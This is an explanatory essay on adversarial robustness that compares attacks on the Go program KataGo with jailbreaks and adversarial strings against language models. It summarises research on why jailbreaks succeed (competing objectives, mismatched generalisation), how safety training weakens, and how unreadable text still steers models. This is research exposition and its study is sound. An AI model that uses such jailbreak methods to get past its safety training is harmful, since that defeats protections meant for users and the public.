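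Tseng and colleagues tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program. In the first, later versions of KataGo had practised on ring positions for over twice as long. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against KataGo. The third was a new program that replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly.

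| Defended program | Visits per move | Weakness | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Needless gift of two stones | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | Ring | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | Ring | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. The researchers' summary, *Beyond the Board*, reports that the 65% in the second row fell to 27% when KataGo had 65,536 visits. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But every defended program still lost to some kind of ring, and Tseng and colleagues say people can easily handle all of these positions.

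Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the program to stop them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a Go program might become fully robust if researchers could generate a much larger variety of attacks.

### A lack of skill or the wrong practice games?

If the objective is to win under the rules of Go, KataGo's weakness is a lack of competence. A perfect player would judge rings correctly without playing worse elsewhere, so Go has no conflict between ordinary strength and robustness like the one in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. More search also made KataGo harder to beat, though only slowly, which fits this reading because search adds computation without changing the goal.

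But KataGo's training measures that goal only indirectly, by rewarding the network for predicting the moves its search prefers and the winners of games it plays against itself. Suppose rings decide one such game in a million. A network that misjudged every ring would predict the wrong winner in only one extra game per million, so its training loss would be almost the same as that of a network that judged rings correctly. But an adversary who could create a ring every time might beat it in almost every game.

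This resembles the chest X-ray case, where the fault lay in choosing data from only two hospitals, except that in Go the learner generates its own data. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium, at which no opponent can do better by changing strategy. A perfect learner would therefore discover the ring attack in games against itself and learn to stop it. On this view, rings were missing from KataGo's practice games because its self-play fell short of the ideal, which is a lack of competence.

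Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely cause, because replacing the convolutional network did not remove the weakness. They suggest that a program that plays only against copies of itself has little incentive to explore, and may settle on a way of judging groups that its games never test.

Self-play can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. One network was purely convolutional, and the other alternated convolutional and transformer blocks. Each played 720 games against the original adversary from positions that already contained a ring.

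| Trained on human games | Error in judging rings | Games lost to the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2.58 | 70.4% |
| Convolutional and transformer | 1.07 | 23.9% |

Both networks learned from the same games, so the difference comes from their design. This supports the competence reading, because a better learner did better with the same data and objective. But the mixed network still did poorly on rings. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted and true owner of the stones, on a scale from −1 to 1. A network that always predicted 0, meaning complete uncertainty, would have an error of about 1.

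Ju and colleagues also tested only the original adversary, and such tests often understate how vulnerable a program is. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer lost 2.5% of games to that adversary at 512 visits, but it lost 78% at 65,536 visits to an adversary trained against it.

The defended versions of KataGo are stronger evidence of a competence deficit than the original KataGo. Their training included many rings and penalised every mistake about them, yet the programs still lost to attacks that used rings with a different size or interior. Tseng and colleagues point out that amateurs easily learn to recognise these shapes. The defended programs therefore had the relevant examples but failed to generalise from them, like the adversarially trained image classifiers that still failed on new images.

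### How safety training fails in language models

Large language models learn to predict text, then to follow instructions, and finally, in safety training, to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that leads a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) note in *Jailbroken* that, unlike most adversarial examples, jailbreaks aim to draw out an ability the model has rather than cause an error, and people can usually understand how they work. A successful jailbreak is therefore not in itself a sign that the model uses patterns people can't see.

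Wei and colleagues propose two explanations for jailbreaks. In **competing objectives**, a prompt makes the model's training to predict text and follow instructions conflict with its safety training. In **mismatched generalisation**, a prompt takes a form that the model learned to understand from its general training data but that its safety training did not cover.

They tested the explanations by using them to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models in 2023. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests tested. When the researchers removed the supposed conflict between objectives from two of the attacks, GPT-4 went back to refusing, which is good evidence that the conflict mattered. Even so, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two explanations a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for these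 failures are still not well understood.

Competing objectives are a specification problem. Suppose training gives a penalty of 5 for a harmful answer and 2 for an unhelpful refusal. A model that minimises the total penalty will refuse an ordinary harmful request. If the wording of a prompt raises the penalty for refusing to 6, the same model will comply, however capable it is. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that scale alone can't solve the problem.

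Developers can change the penalties, though, and greater safety may not reduce usefulness much. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) trained a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters to analyse adversarial prompts explicitly. On three safety benchmarks, attacks succeeded 17 to 30 percentage points less often than against a model trained by a more restrictive method. The restrictive method lowered the model's average score on general tasks by 4.87 points, while the new one raised it by 0.44. As with adversarial training on photographs, much of the apparent loss of usefulness seems to depend on the training method. But safety benchmarks can overstate robustness if attackers adapt to the new defence, as they did in Go.

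Whether mismatched generalisation is a specification problem depends on how broadly we define the safety objective. If the objective is an average over the prompts used in safety training, even a perfect learner could behave in any way on other kinds of prompt, and the failure comes from the choice of data. If the objective is to refuse harmful requests in any form, the failure is a lack of competence, because a learner that generalised better would recognise the request. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) leans towards the competence reading when it describes safety training as prone to overfitting.

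Greater competence at other tasks can make this failure worse. A larger model may handle more kinds of input, and each is a potential gap unless safety training covers it. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

### Does a larger language model resist attack better?

Researchers can agree on a perturbation budget for images, even if it is imperfect, but text has no accepted equivalent. Deleting "not" from "the room was not clean" reverses the meaning, while replacing several words with synonyms may leave it unchanged, so the number of altered words is a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) notes that attacks on text have relied on rules of thumb, such as changing a single character or using synonyms.

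*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) avoids part of this difficulty by leaving the original text intact and letting the attacker add a short string. It studies six tasks with two possible answers, such as whether an email is spam or a film review is positive. Two of the tasks were built so that the added string could not change the right answer, and the researchers checked a sample of texts from the other four by hand. People can see the added string, so this tests whether irrelevant text changes a model's answer, not whether invisible changes do.

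Their main models came from the Pythia family, which share a design and a pretraining dataset and ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on 20,000 examples per task, with no attacked texts, and counted how often an attack turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The results varied by task:

- On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against the largest.
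- On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about fifty times smaller.
- On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no clear difference.

The film reviews fit the competence reading, because accuracy on unaltered reviews also rose, from 86% to about 96%. On spam, even the smallest model was 98% accurate, so the standard objective had little further accuracy to reward, and robustness showed no steady trend. We would expect roughly this result if the objective neither rewarded nor penalized robustness. The word-length task fits neither pattern well, since accuracy rose from 88% to 96% without a gain in robustness.

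The larger models in this comparison had more parameters but no more training data, so the results don't show how robust a learner would become if both increased. Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models, which had trained on far more text, and found that size helped on some tasks but not others.

Adversarial training had a much more consistent effect. Five rounds of training that included attacked texts cut the success rate of attacks on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, though each round took more computation.

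The protection depended on where the string appeared. The researchers trained the models with the string at the end of the text, then moved it. When it was 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it was at the beginning, no model resisted it reliably. Scale helped models generalise to attacks close to those in training, as it did for the image classifiers that faced unfamiliar norms.

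For a model of a given size, attackers also had an advantage. When both sides doubled their computation, attacks succeeded more often. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

### Can models learn from text that people cannot read?

Some adversarial text looks like gibberish but may contain useful patterns that people can't read. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) investigated this by searching for scrambled versions of harmless sentences that look like noise to a person but that two language models could still turn back into the original. They then gave the scrambled text to five other models and asked questions about it in plain English.

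| Average accuracy of the five other models | Original text | Words shuffled, symbols added | Scrambled by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about invented facts | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Simple arithmetic problems | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The search started from the shuffled text in the middle column, so it added something that separately trained models could use. The usefulness of the scrambled text therefore isn't just a quirk of the two models used in the search.

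In another experiment, Duan and colleagues trained models to follow instructions with 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers. They scrambled the instructions but left the answers as they were. Judged on ordinary instructions, the resulting models did about as well as models trained on readable ones, winning 49.7% of direct comparisons on average. A second benchmark included two useful controls:

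| Benchmark score by type of training instruction | Readable | Scrambled | Random symbols | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.557 | 0.547 | 0.499 | 0.516 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.526 | 0.582 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.760 | 0.748 | 0.627 | 0.631 |

The two smaller models scored within about four points of each other whether they were trained on the answers alone or with readable instructions, so their results depend little on what the scrambled text contains. The result for the largest model is more convincing, because removing the instructions lowered its score by almost 13 points but scrambling them lowered it by about one.

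This is the closest counterpart in text to the relabelled datasets of Ilyas and colleagues, but it lacks the misleading labels that made D_det a strict test. The answers are correct, and many of the original words remain. Duan and colleagues found that these words had the most influence on a model's internal state, and that the method worked much worse when the search excluded them. The models may therefore have learned mostly from readable words in the wrong order, much as robust features that leak into D_rand can raise accuracy.

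*Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) studied adversarial strings more directly. It reported that some contain meaningful features, and that harmless training data can introduce features that weaken a model's safety training. But it concentrated on features that people can identify, such as a writing style, and left open whether language models also use features that people can't.

A strict test would repeat the D_det experiment with ordinary texts, edited so that a model misclassifies them but readers see no change in meaning. Researchers would first need a reliable limit on what an edit may change, because otherwise some of the edited texts might really belong to their new class.
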